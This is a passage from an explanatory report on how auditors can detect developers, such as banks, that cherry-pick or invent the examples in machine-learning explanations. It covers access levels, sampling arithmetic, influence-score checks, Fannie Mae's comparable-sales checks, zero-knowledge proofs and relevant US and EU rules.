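People can also put too much faith in examples that nobody has tampered with. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of image explanations with 950 crowd workers, 50 in each study. Two of the methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes to explain why a bird was classified as a particular species. ProtoTree compares the bird with one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree.

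In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

| | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

ProtoTree's explanations hardly helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In a second task, people picked the correct prediction out of four 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. People's ratings of how similar the matched patches looked were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's scores.

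The researchers attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They may be right, but someone guessing at random would also accept half of the wrong predictions, so ProtoPNet's 53.6% acceptance rate is weak evidence of bias. The study can't show how much the prototypes increased participants' belief in the predictions, because it had no group without explanations. It left out such a group because the species names were hidden, so those participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

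*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how many of these models reach a decision. Participants might have done better with the full explanation. But the full explanation is complicated, and HIVE's researchers had simplified it after trying it out on people.

Baniecki and Biecek cite this bias as a reason people might overlook their car prototypes in a bird classifier, but they didn't test that on people.

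### Would professional auditors do better?

None of these experiments gave professional auditors hand-picked examples, so we can only infer how auditors would respond from how other people did. Auditors may do better because their job is to be suspicious, they have more time than a crowd worker who spends about 14 minutes on a study, and they can ask for more material. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six further participants explore different explanations of the biased bail model, only one trusted it, but six people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

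Experience alone may not teach auditors to discount selected examples enough. Farina's students still discounted too little after 15 rounds of immediate, complete feedback, and an auditor may never learn which examples a developer left out. Professional training doesn't remove the bias toward a convenient answer either, as the appraisers who knew the contract price showed. Auditors probably err in the same direction as the students and crowd workers, but those studies are a poor guide to how much.

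Correll and colleagues' design would need only a few changes to answer the question. Auditors could all review the same discriminatory model, with some seeing the true nearest neighbours and others seeing neighbours the developer had hand-picked. Telling half of each group how many cases the developer had to choose from would show whether knowing this makes auditors sceptical enough to avoid being misled.

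## What can an auditor detect with different levels of access?

An auditor who has the developer's full procedure can catch the developer breaking its own selection rule if she checks enough cases. With only part of the procedure, she often can't tell cherry-picking from chance, and with only the explanations, she can rarely detect it. No level of access rules out omission, because the alternatives a developer tried and discarded don't appear in the procedure it hands over.

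Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The model, data, code, random seeds and ranking rule | Rerun everything and compare the results |
| Partial | Some of these, such as code without seeds or a model she can only query | Check some steps and estimate the rest |
| Explanations only | The explanations the developer gave out | Look for contradictions between them |

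### Rerunning the full procedure

Hinns and colleagues tested full access on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers often use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A program called DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for each person, each from a different random seed. The developer claimed to report the counterfactual closest to the person's real record, but avoided any that changed the person's sex, marital status or family relationship.

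The auditor reran the procedure for ten people and found that some of the reported counterfactuals weren't the closest of the ten. Two counterfactuals are rarely equally close, so a developer who skips the closest one usually has to report one that scores visibly worse.

The developer then claimed to prefer the counterfactual that changed the fewest features. The auditor checked the same ten people and found nothing wrong. Several counterfactuals often change the same number of features, so the developer could choose among them without reporting a worse score. When the auditor checked 100 people, she found discrepancies in eight cases.

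She compared only the scores. If the developer had also stated a tie-breaking rule, such as "lowest seed first", she could have checked whether it reported the right one of the tied counterfactuals, and might well have found more than eight discrepancies.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose 8% of a developer's explanations would show a discrepancy if checked. Each randomly chosen case has a 92% chance of looking fine, so an auditor who checks ten has a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of finding no discrepancies and a 57% chance of finding at least one. In general, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of cases with a discrepancy and k is the number of cases checked.

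| Share of cases with a discrepancy | Chance that 10 cases catch one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 8% | 57% | 36 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |

Finding no discrepancies in ten cases is weak evidence of honesty. At 95% confidence, it rules out only discrepancy rates above 26%, whereas finding none in 100 cases rules out rates above 3%.

The 8% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 cases. The true rate in this experiment could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%, so an auditor might need as few as 20 cases or as many as 85.

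The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor picks the cases at random and the developer can't predict her choice. In the experiment, she used the first people in the test data. A real developer could guess that and take more care with their cases.

### Real examples can all be re-ranked

An auditor who checks nearest neighbours doesn't need to sample. If the bank has 10,000 past applicants in its pool and has issued 10,000 explanations, an ordinary computer can calculate all 100 million distances in minutes. She can then compare every list the bank has issued with the correct one, and will notice even a single swapped case.

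This works if the distance involves no randomness and the bank has stated its tie-breaking rule. She also needs the pool as it stood on the day of each explanation, because new applicants keep joining and a list that was correct in March may look wrong against the records from June.

She still can't see whether the bank tried several distances and kept the one whose neighbours looked best. Hinns and colleagues advise auditors to test how much the explanations depend on choices like this, which takes fairly little computation when the pool of procedures is finite. For the earlier bank, the auditor could run all 1,080 procedures it could choose from. If only 11 of them keep approved men out of the refused women's lists as thoroughly as the bank's own procedure does, a bank choosing at random would have had about a 1% chance of picking one of those 11. That would be a good reason to ask the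 bank when and why it chose its procedure, though not proof of cherry-picking, because the 1,080 procedures aren't all equally sensible and the bank may have had a good reason for its choice.

### Catching invented influence scores

Yadav and colleagues, who altered models to move chosen examples up the influence ranking, also describe a test to catch developers who make up the influence scores. The auditor needs the model's parameters and the ability to submit test cases, but not the training data.

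In the influence formula, only the test gradient depends on the test case. The other two factors can be combined into a single table C, with one column for each training example, so the scores for a test case t are

I(t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ C

The table C is the same for every test case. If the model has d parameters, the auditor submits d test cases with independent gradients (none is a combination of the others) and solves for C from their scores. She then submits d more cases and uses C to predict their scores. If the developer's scores differ from her predictions, the developer didn't calculate them with the formula. This tests the rank of the full table of scores, which is the number of independent rows it contains and can't be higher than d if the developer used the formula.

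In the example of the bank with a single parameter θ, the applicant at x = 1 had 16 times as much influence as the applicant at x = 3 when θ = 2. That ratio has to be the same for every test applicant, because changing the test applicant multiplies both scores by the same number. If the bank reports a ratio of 16 to 1 for one refusal and 5 to 1 for another, it must have invented at least one of them.

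If the bank had set θ to 0.5, the ratio would have been about 0.7 to 1, again for every test applicant. A bank that picked its θ to get a flattering ranking passes the test, because it applied the formula correctly to the altered model. Invented scores would also pass if the bank kept them in a constant ratio. In both cases the auditor needs the training data to recalculate the scores and check whether honest training would have produced that model.

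The test takes 2d queries, where d is the number of model parameters. A logistic regression with 20 features and a constant requires only 42 queries, but one of the image classifiers that Yadav and colleagues altered has about 207,000 parameters and would require more than 400,000.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a stronger check. Good scores should predict how a model's output would change if it were trained on only part of the data. The auditor can train her own models on random parts of the data and measure how far off the predictions are.

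A small error isn't enough to show that the influence scores are honest. In one example, the developer's scores have an average squared error of 0.22, while the best possible scores would have an error of 0.022. A developer who pays data suppliers by influence could halve every score to save money, and an auditor who checked only the error's size might accept the result. The protocol therefore estimates how much worse the developer's scores are than the best possible ones.

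The number of models the auditor must train depends on how precise she wants to be, not on the size of the dataset. Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the work. This still takes far less computation than calculating such scores from scratch, for which an earlier study trained three million small networks.

The auditor and the developer first have to agree on the training data, the type of model and the training objective. The auditor compares the scores with models trained by the agreed method, so a developer can't gain anything by altering its own model. But the check can miss small changes. If each training example has an even chance of being included, the excess error equals the sum of the squared differences between the reported scores and the best ones. With a tolerance of 0.01, a developer could shift one score by 0.1, which may be enough to change which example ranks first.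 Karchmer and colleagues also warn that an honest developer could fail a check with a strict tolerance if its method of estimating influence is inaccurate.

### Code without the random seeds

With partial access, an auditor might get the code but not the seeds. Hinns and colleagues tested whether she could then recognise cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations. They again used random forests and DiCE on the Adult data. DiCE could change any feature in half of the runs and only the non-sensitive ones in the rest, a restriction that a developer might use to hide the role of sex.

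The experiment used 50 seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, which gave 100 pairs of runs with the same seeds. Each run generated counterfactuals for the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run's counterfactuals changed fewer features on average than the other run's, which counts as better, although we would expect restricted runs to score worse because they have fewer changes to choose from.

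This happens because the version of DiCE tested stops at the first counterfactual it finds instead of searching for the best one. It changes one feature at random, then two, and so on, until a change works. Removing some features can steer it towards more useful ones. The DiCE seed also affected the results more than the model seed did, and switching to another version of DiCE affected them even more. An auditor who sees an unusual average therefore can't tell whether the developer hid something or just had an unlucky seed.

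### Querying the model

Many auditors can't inspect a model but can submit cases and see its decisions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much explanations help such an auditor find out whether a feature such as sex affects a model's decisions. Without explanations, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex until she finds a pair with different decisions. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, she needs 299 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

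Truthful explanations can save her most of this work. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, and for such a model a single counterfactual is enough. The shortest way to change the decision is to change every feature in proportion to its weight. If the closest counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, sex has no weight in the model. (This treats sex as a number that can change by a fraction. Software that allows only a complete switch from female to male breaks the proportion.)

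For a decision tree, the explanation can be the series of questions that led to the decision. An auditor given these explanations needed 54 queries on average to find out that one tree trained on credit data used sex as a feature, while random testing took 905.

All this assumes that the developer is truthful. Yadav and colleagues point out that if the developer answers every query from some other model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, she can check the explanations. For a counterfactual, she can submit random applications closer to the original. If the model approves one, she can continue the search from there. But random sampling can miss a closer counterfactual, and for some types of model it is very hard to prove that none exists.

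Checking explanations can also take more queries than the explanations save. Yadav and colleagues show this with anchors, explanations that describe a range of similar cases and state what share of them get the same decision. By their formula, verifying that share at 95% confidence takes 738 random cases to be within 5 percentage points, and 18,445 to be within 1 point. An auditor who ignores the anchors and submits pairs of cases instead needs only 59 pairs to detect a model that treats the two cases differently in 5% of pairs, or 299 if it does so in 1%. They conclude that when a developer is likely to lie, an auditor does better without the anchors. Bordt and colleagues also advise testing the model directly.

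Direct tests can also be manipulated, because a developer who recognises the auditor's queries can change the answers. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that the developer has to change only two answers to pass, since each one moves a group's rate by half a point.

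The auditor can guard against this by including cases for which she already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because she submitted them earlier through the company's public service. If the developer changes m of n answers, an auditor with k known cases will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, where q is the chance that the developer can't tell a known case from the others. Apart from q, the calculation is the same as before. If the developer changed 8% of its answers, an auditor with 36 known cases would catch it 95% of the time if the developer could recognise none of them, and 77% of the time if it could recognise half.

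If the developer changed only two of the 400 answers, an auditor with 36 known cases would catch it only 17% of the time, even if the developer recognised none of those cases. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to know the real answers to 311 of the 400 applications. The formula gives 598 because it allows the same case to come up twice. Larger violations are much easier to catch. If the gap were ten points above the limit, the developer would have to change 20 answers, and 59 known cases would be enough for a 95% chance.

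Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then run the same searches itself and deleted what it found. A developer that knows which explanations an auditor will check could likewise follow its selection rule only for those.

### A dataset that the developer picked

A developer may also hand over a sample of its records instead of giving access to the model. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a sample from an unfair system can look fair and still be hard to tell from a random sample, even for someone who knows the true distribution.

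More recent results are somewhat better for auditors. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies an authority that can compare the developer's sample with the full dataset. The authority uses seven statistical tests, two of them based on maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used to choose prototypes. The paper measures fairness by dividing the less favoured group's rate of positive decisions by the other group's rate. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a common legal minimum is 0.8.

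The researchers created misleading samples in several ways and recorded the highest ratio that got past all seven tests. Each sample contained 10% or 20% of the records, which was 500 or 1,000 people for the Adult data and 2,000 or 4,000 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
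| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None above the true ratio |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On the first four datasets, no undetected sample came close to 0.8. The tests did worse on the income and travel data, where the true ratio was already near 0.7 and a small distortion was enough to reach 0.8. They also did badly on the bank fraud data, where only about 1% of cases have the rarer outcome, so a few records make a large difference. Doubling the sample size lowered the highest undetected ratio on every dataset, and Lafargue and colleagues consider a large sample the most effective protection.

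Lafargue and colleagues also tried Fukuchi and colleagues' method on the Adult data. Only five of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, and all five were of the smaller size. The method is designed to keep people's personal features looking natural, but several of the tests also measure how group membership relates to decisions. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it wasn't designed to give up some apparent fairness for a better chance of passing.

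An authority with the full dataset can calculate the true ratio directly, so it doesn't need these tests to discover that the model is unfair. The tests are still useful for showing that the developer submitted a misleading sample. They can't judge a list of five neighbours, because they need hundreds of records and because neighbours are meant to resemble one applicant rather than the whole population.

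### Explanations only

People who have only their own explanations can sometimes catch a developer by comparing them. The loan applicant from earlier has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, in thousands of euros. The bank says it shows the three nearest past applicants, weighting income and debt equally, and it shows her B, A and E. Another refused applicant has D on his list. By comparing letters, the two can work out that D is 9.00 from her and B is 9.22. Since D is closer than B, it should have been on her list, so the bank broke its own rule.

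If the bank never stated its weights, an auditor can't use the letters to prove cherry-picking. The bank can reply that it doubles all income differences, and with those weights B, A and E are the nearest three.

Hinns and colleagues prove a general version of this for counterfactuals. They assume the developer may use any model, explanation method and utility function. Every possible explanation can then be produced by some combination of model and method, so every explanation is admissible. To rule out cherry-picking, the auditor would have to compare the explanation she was given with every possible one, and without any restrictions there is no general procedure for doing so. She can't prove that the developer cherry-picked either, because for any explanation, some utility function ranks it first.

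This is an extreme case, because real developers use particular software on particular models. Hinns and colleagues note that computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the number of possible explanations is usually finite. But it is typically enormous. With 20 features and ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ different applications, and a computer that tested a million a second would need about three million years to test them all. Once the developer has stated its ranking rule, an auditor can prove that an explanation is not the best by finding a single better one, which can be much quicker.

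An auditor who knows that the model is simple can also rule out some combinations of explanations. Banks, for example, have long used linear scorecards. Suppose a bank tells a woman who earns €40,000 that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €55,000, and tells a man who earns €60,000 that it would have approved his if he had earned €45,000. In a linear model, extra income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so no linear model could have produced both explanations.

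The bank must have misdescribed its model or its explanations, and the applicants can show this without access to either. Hinns and colleagues treat this as a side case. The applicants' argument works only if the bank uses a simple type of model, such as a scorecard, and not a highly flexible one, such as a large neural network.

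## Which audit procedures take the choice of examples away from the developer?

An auditor can take most of the choice of examples away from the developer by fixing the selection rule and the records in advance, drawing the cases herself, and redoing the ranking. For a small credit model, most of this takes little work. The developer can still choose a flattering rule or model by trying many in private before fixing one.

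Property appraisal already has a working precedent in Collateral Underwriter, a program Fannie Mae launched in January 2015 to assess the risk in appraisals. According to Fannie Mae's *Collateral Underwriter (CU) FAQs* (2015), lenders can get the program's feedback in real time through the portal where they submit appraisals. Part of that feedback concerns whether the appraiser picked the right comparables.

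### How Fannie Mae checks an appraiser's comparables

The program builds its own example pool from the appraisals that Fannie Mae has collected, excluding sales after the appraisal date. It estimates how much differences in sale date, location and physical features matter in the local market, then ranks the sales by similarity to the appraised house. Fannie Mae's *Appraiser Comparable Sales Selection Message* explains that the sale needing the fewest adjustments ranks first. If the appraiser's comparables rank substantially lower than the program's, the lender gets a message.

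In an example from Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales Message*, an appraiser valued a house at $575,000, but the program found many sales that were more similar to the house than the appraiser's were, and most of them had sold for less, even after adjustment. The lender can compare both sets of sales on a map and in a ranked table. It should then check whether the program missed a feature such as a pool or an outbuilding, and whether the other sales support a different value. If they do, the lender may ask the appraiser about a few of the most representative ones.

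The program separately checks how an appraiser describes, adjusts and weights the comparables, because ranking them doesn't address those steps. According to Fannie Mae's *Appraisal Quality Flag*, the program compares descriptions of the same sale across reports, which could expose the kind of misreporting that Eriksen and colleagues found. It also compares each appraiser's adjustments with its own estimates and with those of other local appraisers, and looks for anomalies in how the appraiser gets from adjusted prices to a final value. Fannie Mae's *Quality Insider* (2022) pairs sample messages with common defects, such as comparables in an unsuitable location.

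Appraisers still have some choice over which sales to cite. The ten equally good sales from the earlier example would all rank near the top, so an appraiser who cited the three most expensive would probably get no message about selection. A lender can also resubmit a revised appraisal as often as it likes, and Fannie Mae considers only the latest version if it reviews the loan after buying it. This lets lenders correct mistakes, but they could also keep making changes until the warnings stop.

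### Has it made appraisals better?

Most of the published evidence comes from Fannie Mae. Williamson (2023), in *How We Manage Appraisal Quality*, reports that in the second half of 2022 the program warned of possible overvaluation in slightly more than 15% of submitted appraisals and possible undervaluation in about 4%. Williamson, a Fannie Mae executive, also says that appraisers were much more likely to revise their values after a warning, but gives no figures. Appraisals with warnings probably contained more mistakes to begin with. A fair test would hide the warnings for a random half of the appraisals that trigger them, then compare the two halves.

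Fannie Mae also scans appraisals for phrases such as "desirable neighborhood", which may suggest bias. It wrote to 1,553 appraisers about such phrases after its first scan in 2021, and 78.6% of them had no new findings in later appraisals. Appraisers seem to respond to a check they know about, but dropping a phrase is easier than changing how they value houses.

Problems with comparables have continued. MBA NewsLink's *MBA Premier Member Q&A*, an interview with a valuation executive, reports that nearly half of the defects Fannie Mae finds in its discretionary loan reviews concern the property, and that inadequate adjustments to comparables are among the most common. Eriksen and colleagues found that the main bias in appraisals from 2013 to 2017 was in the weights, which a ranking of comparables can't correct. Their main figures combine the years before and after the launch, so they don't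 show whether the program reduced the bias. No independent study seems to show this either.

Many appraisers disliked the program from the start. Just before the launch, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Will Fannie’s New Appraisal App Raise Costs, Bog Down Closings?* described fears of higher costs and slower sales. HousingWire's *Does Fannie Mae support appraisers?* objected that Fannie Mae would use appraisers' own work to "punitively rate" them against their peers, and that those with low scores might end up on a watch list. The worry had some basis, since Williamson writes that in the worst cases, Fannie Mae reviews every loan that relies on an appraiser's work or stops accepting that work. Comparing appraisers with their peers is also a weak test because if most local appraisers aim for the contract price, one more who does so will look normal.

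A bank's explanation software is easier to check than an appraiser. An appraiser may have good reason to pass over a highly ranked sale, such as knowing that its kitchen was much newer. Software that is meant to follow a stated rule doesn't use such outside knowledge, so any departure from the ranking is either an error or cherry-picking.

### Fixing the rule and the seeds

Hinns and colleagues recommend that developers disclose every setting behind an explanation, including the random seeds and the amount of computation. They would measure computation in steps instead of seconds, because a faster computer searches further in the same time and may return a different counterfactual. If a method involves chance, they suggest a policy that either fixes the seeds in advance or requires the developer to combine results from several seeds.

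A fixed rule stops the developer from switching to another distance measure after seeing an awkward list of neighbours, but the developer can still run private trials before declaring the rule. Suppose one seed in ten produces explanations that hide a bias. A developer who tries ten seeds has a 65% chance of finding at least one that does, and can then declare it. If the auditor supplies the seed after the developer has fixed everything else, the chance that it hides the bias is only 10%.

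A bank that writes its own rule for choosing examples can write one that makes its model look good. Hinns and colleagues therefore want each industry to agree on standards for the ranking measure, the changes a counterfactual may make, the types of model and the explanation methods. This would take the choice away from individual banks, but any flaw in the standards would affect all of them. For example, if the standards allowed only changes that an applicant can make, no bank's counterfactuals would reveal sex discrimination.

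### Cases that the auditor draws

A developer, such as a bank, that picks the cases for an audit or can guess them can follow its rule for choosing examples in those cases and ignore it in the rest. The auditor should therefore draw cases at random from a complete log of explanations the bank has already sent to applicants, because the bank can't change those without contradicting the applicants' copies. A few dozen cases are usually enough to find a common violation, but a rare one may take hundreds.

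The log may be incomplete, so the auditor should compare the number of refusals in it with the bank's other records. A random draw also can't expose a rule for producing explanations that misleads in every case, because every explanation drawn will follow that rule.

### Full lists and opposing examples

With equal weights, the six past applicants from earlier ranked D, F, B, C, A, E, and the bank had approved D, F and C. If the bank searched only its past refusals, it would show B, A and E. If it also had to give each case's rank in the whole pool, the reader would learn that these three came third, fifth and sixth, and could ask who came first.

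The selection rule could also require opposing examples, such as the two nearest approvals and the two nearest refusals. The applicant would then see D and F next to B and A, and notice that both approved applicants were slightly closer to her than either refused applicant. For prototypes, the bank would also show the criticisms. For influence scores, it would show the training examples that counted against its decision along with those that supported it.

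Full lists make it harder for the bank to hide cases by changing how many it shows, but they can't reveal applicants it deleted from the pool or facts it left out of the descriptions. They also contain other people's financial records. An auditor can read those under a duty of confidentiality, but the applicant will probably have to accept a short list that identifies nobody.

### Ranking by several distances

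A developer that knows which measure an auditor will use can aim for a good score on it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study this problem for platforms that recommend posts and videos. In their model, an auditor uses an automatic detector to score each item for harm, and the platform passes if its average score stays below a limit. The platform can lower its score by showing the same harmful post with a caption that the detector misses.

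One proposal is to group all versions of an item that mean the same thing and give each version the highest score in its group, so the platform gains nothing by changing captions. In one invented test set, a harmful item scored only 0.10 when disguised, so a limit of 0.20 on the average score put no cap on the share of harmful material people saw. With the new scores, every harmful item got at least 0.85, and the same limit guaranteed that at most 23.5% of what people saw was harmful (0.20/0.85).

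An auditor can apply the same idea to the choice of distance measure. She could count the approvals among the three nearest past applicants, since approvals of similar people cast doubt on a refusal. For our applicant, the count is two with equal weights, zero when the weight on income is doubled, and three when the weight on debt is doubled. If the auditor always takes the highest count across these measures, the result is three whichever measure the bank prefers.

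However, two captions with the same meaning are equally harmful, while one distance may be better than another. Adding distances can raise the highest count but never lower it, so an auditor who tries enough of them can make almost any refusal look doubtful. She should therefore choose a short list of reasonable distances before seeing any results, and report the whole range. Banks would have an interest in which distances are chosen, and Burnat and Davidson don't analyze bargaining over that choice.

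### Deleting the cited training data

If the bank claims that five past applications had the most influence on a refusal, the auditor can delete them from the training data, retrain the model and see how much the applicant's estimated chance of repayment changes. The auditor can then do the same with, say, 99 random sets of five. If the bank had also picked its five at random, there would be only a 1% chance that deleting them changed the estimate the most.

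Passing this test shows that the five applications matter, but others may matter more. If the model is simple, the auditor can check this by deleting each application in turn and retraining the model after each deletion. With 10,000 applications and one second per retraining, this takes under three hours. She can then use the same 10,000 retrained models to check the list for every other refusal, without calculating any influence scores.

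Deleting only one example can miss the effect of duplicates. If the file contains ten copies of an application, deleting one may change almost nothing, even though deleting all ten might reverse the decision.

Retraining exposes invented or badly estimated scores, but not a bank that chose its training settings to get a flattering ranking, because the auditor uses the same settings. Retraining is also much harder to apply to neural networks, whose results vary between training runs. The auditor would have to train many copies with and without the five examples to separate their effect from chance, which is far too expensive for a large language model.

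### Reference data that the developer can't see

A developer may give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives its customers. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the developer time to prepare. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who submits her own cases, for which she already has the correct answers. She checks whether the model treats two groups equally. She also checks whether it makes more mistakes than an honest model would, because a developer who changes answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong.

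The developer must not know what the auditor expects. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows this can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and honest. A public dataset therefore offers no protection against a developer willing to cheat.

Even with secret data, the auditor's chance of success depends on how far the correct answers are from the nearest set of fair ones. If the correct answers are already fair, she can't catch anyone. If the distance is as large as the error she tolerates from an honest model, she catches every developer who gives fair answers instead of the correct ones.

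For values in between, the researchers assume that all models within her tolerance are equally likely. With 100 questions, the auditor then catches about 20% of manipulators if the gap is a tenth of her tolerance, 74% if it is a fifth and 98% if it is three tenths. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper's formula, which has a minus sign where the geometry requires a plus and can give probabilities above 100%.)

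The researchers also ran experiments on US census records and photographs of celebrities. Without a limit on errors, developers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. The researchers then limited errors and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 questions. When the model's task was to recognise smiles, the unfairness that could escape detection fell to zero as the number of questions grew. In the other three tests, some unfairness stayed hidden even with thousands of questions.

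Smiles are easy to recognise, so a model's real answers contain few mistakes and falsified ones stand out. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so some unfairness will probably stay hidden from a credit auditor.

Secret records could also help protect the example pool, a use that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a consumer group has collected decision letters from past applicants, including D. An auditor with those letters can check that each applicant appears in the pool with the right facts and outcome. If the bank has deleted D and F, the auditor will find that D is missing. This works best against large deletions, because if only one person is missing, the auditor is unlikely to have that person's letter.

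### What a cryptographic proof shows

Most of these checks require access to the model or its data, which a bank may refuse to share because they are trade secrets. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof, a system that lets a customer check an explanation without seeing the model's parameters.

The bank commits to those parameters and sends a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation. The proof is a small file that lets the customer's computer check that the bank did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret data used in it.

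The tested version covers LIME's feature lists. LIME generates points near the customer's record, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The proof shows that the points came from the shared random seed, that the outputs came from the committed model, and that the weighted sum fits them almost as well as possible. The bank therefore can't use one model for its decisions and another for its explanations.

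Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard income and credit datasets, using small models: two-layer neural networks with 16 hidden units per layer and forests of five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 invented points and named up to five features. For the neural networks, a typical proof took 1.2 minutes on a large server. At that rate, proving 10,000 explanations one after another would take about eight days. Preparing the neural networks for the proof system lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

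One variant comes close to an example-based explanation. It starts at the customer's record and moves in a few random directions until the model's decision changes, then applies LIME at the nearest such point. The proof shows that the bank found this counterfactual by the stated search, but not that it is the closest one, because the search tries only a few directions. The proof took 4.9 minutes to generate, and a customer's computer could check it in 0.3 seconds.

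A version for nearest neighbours would also need a commitment to the example pool. The bank would have to prove that every case it left out is at least as far away as the ones it shows.

A valid proof shows only that the bank did the calculation it promised. The proof would still be valid if the bank had picked the most flattering of 50 models, or if the agreed rule limited the search to past refusals.

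An auditor who can inspect the bank's files in confidence doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. The bank can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, mixed with a secret random number so nobody can guess the contents. When the auditor receives the files and the number, she can recalculate the fingerprints in seconds, and they won't match the published ones if the bank has changed even one record.

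### Proofs of honest training

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a developer from training a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. To address this, they suggest proofs of training, which show that a committed model was trained on committed data by a stated procedure. They cite *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), by Garg and colleagues, and later work on deep neural networks.

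With such a proof, the bank with a single parameter θ could present only a model that its declared penalty produces. It could still try several penalties in private and prove whichever result it prefers. To prevent this, someone outside the bank would have to set the penalty, or at least the rule for choosing it, before training. A proof of training also can't show that the training file is complete or that its records are true.

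Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that cryptographic audits are more intrusive and technically restrictive than querying a model, and that these audits have yet to be adopted. If the model is a simple scorecard, an auditor who has the training file can retrain it herself.

### What the law supplies

A US rule on automated valuation models took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). It applies mainly to mortgage lenders and companies that bundle mortgages into securities, when they use a computer model to value a borrower's main home.

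*Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), a guide from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, lists five standards set by a rule on these models. Companies must test and review random samples. They also need controls meant to keep the estimates reliable, prevent data tampering, limit conflicts of interest and uphold anti-discrimination law.

The guide doesn't specify a sample size or who should draw the sample. Lenders shouldn't rely solely on a vendor's account of its own testing, but they don't have to run their own tests if they can properly evaluate the vendor's. The rule also excludes models that licensed appraisers use to prepare an appraisal and models that review finished valuations. The second exclusion seems to cover Collateral Underwriter's checks on appraisals.

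Six agencies received about 50 comments on their draft of the rule, according to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Some commenters wanted the rule to apply to the companies that build the models, arguing that lenders can't control how the models work. Others wanted an independent body to test the models. The agencies agreed that independent testers could be useful but didn't set up such a body, and they kept the duties on lenders and issuers.

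In the EU, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (case C-203/22) requires companies to explain how they reached an automated decision, but it doesn't clearly require them to disclose how they selected the examples in an explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Trade secrecy therefore doesn't justify withholding the procedure from every outsider.

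The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Article 74 gives public authorities access to a system's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks haven't been enough.

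An authority with this access could repeat many of the checks described above. Private auditors and applicants don't get the same access, and the Act doesn't prescribe a method for choosing examples. Hinns and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the EU's data protection law limits how complex a model may be.

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for credit models. An auditor should therefore check which duties already apply to a bank before relying on them.

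### One protocol for a credit model

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past applicants, has issued 10,000 explanations and uses a 20-feature scorecard. An audit could combine the safeguards in this order. The costs are rough estimates, and the protocol as a whole is untested.

| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 1. The regulator or auditor sets the selection rule, a few alternative distances and the method for choosing training settings. | Several meetings |
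| 2. The bank publishes commitments to its training file, model, code and each day's example pool. | Seconds of computing a day, plus storage |
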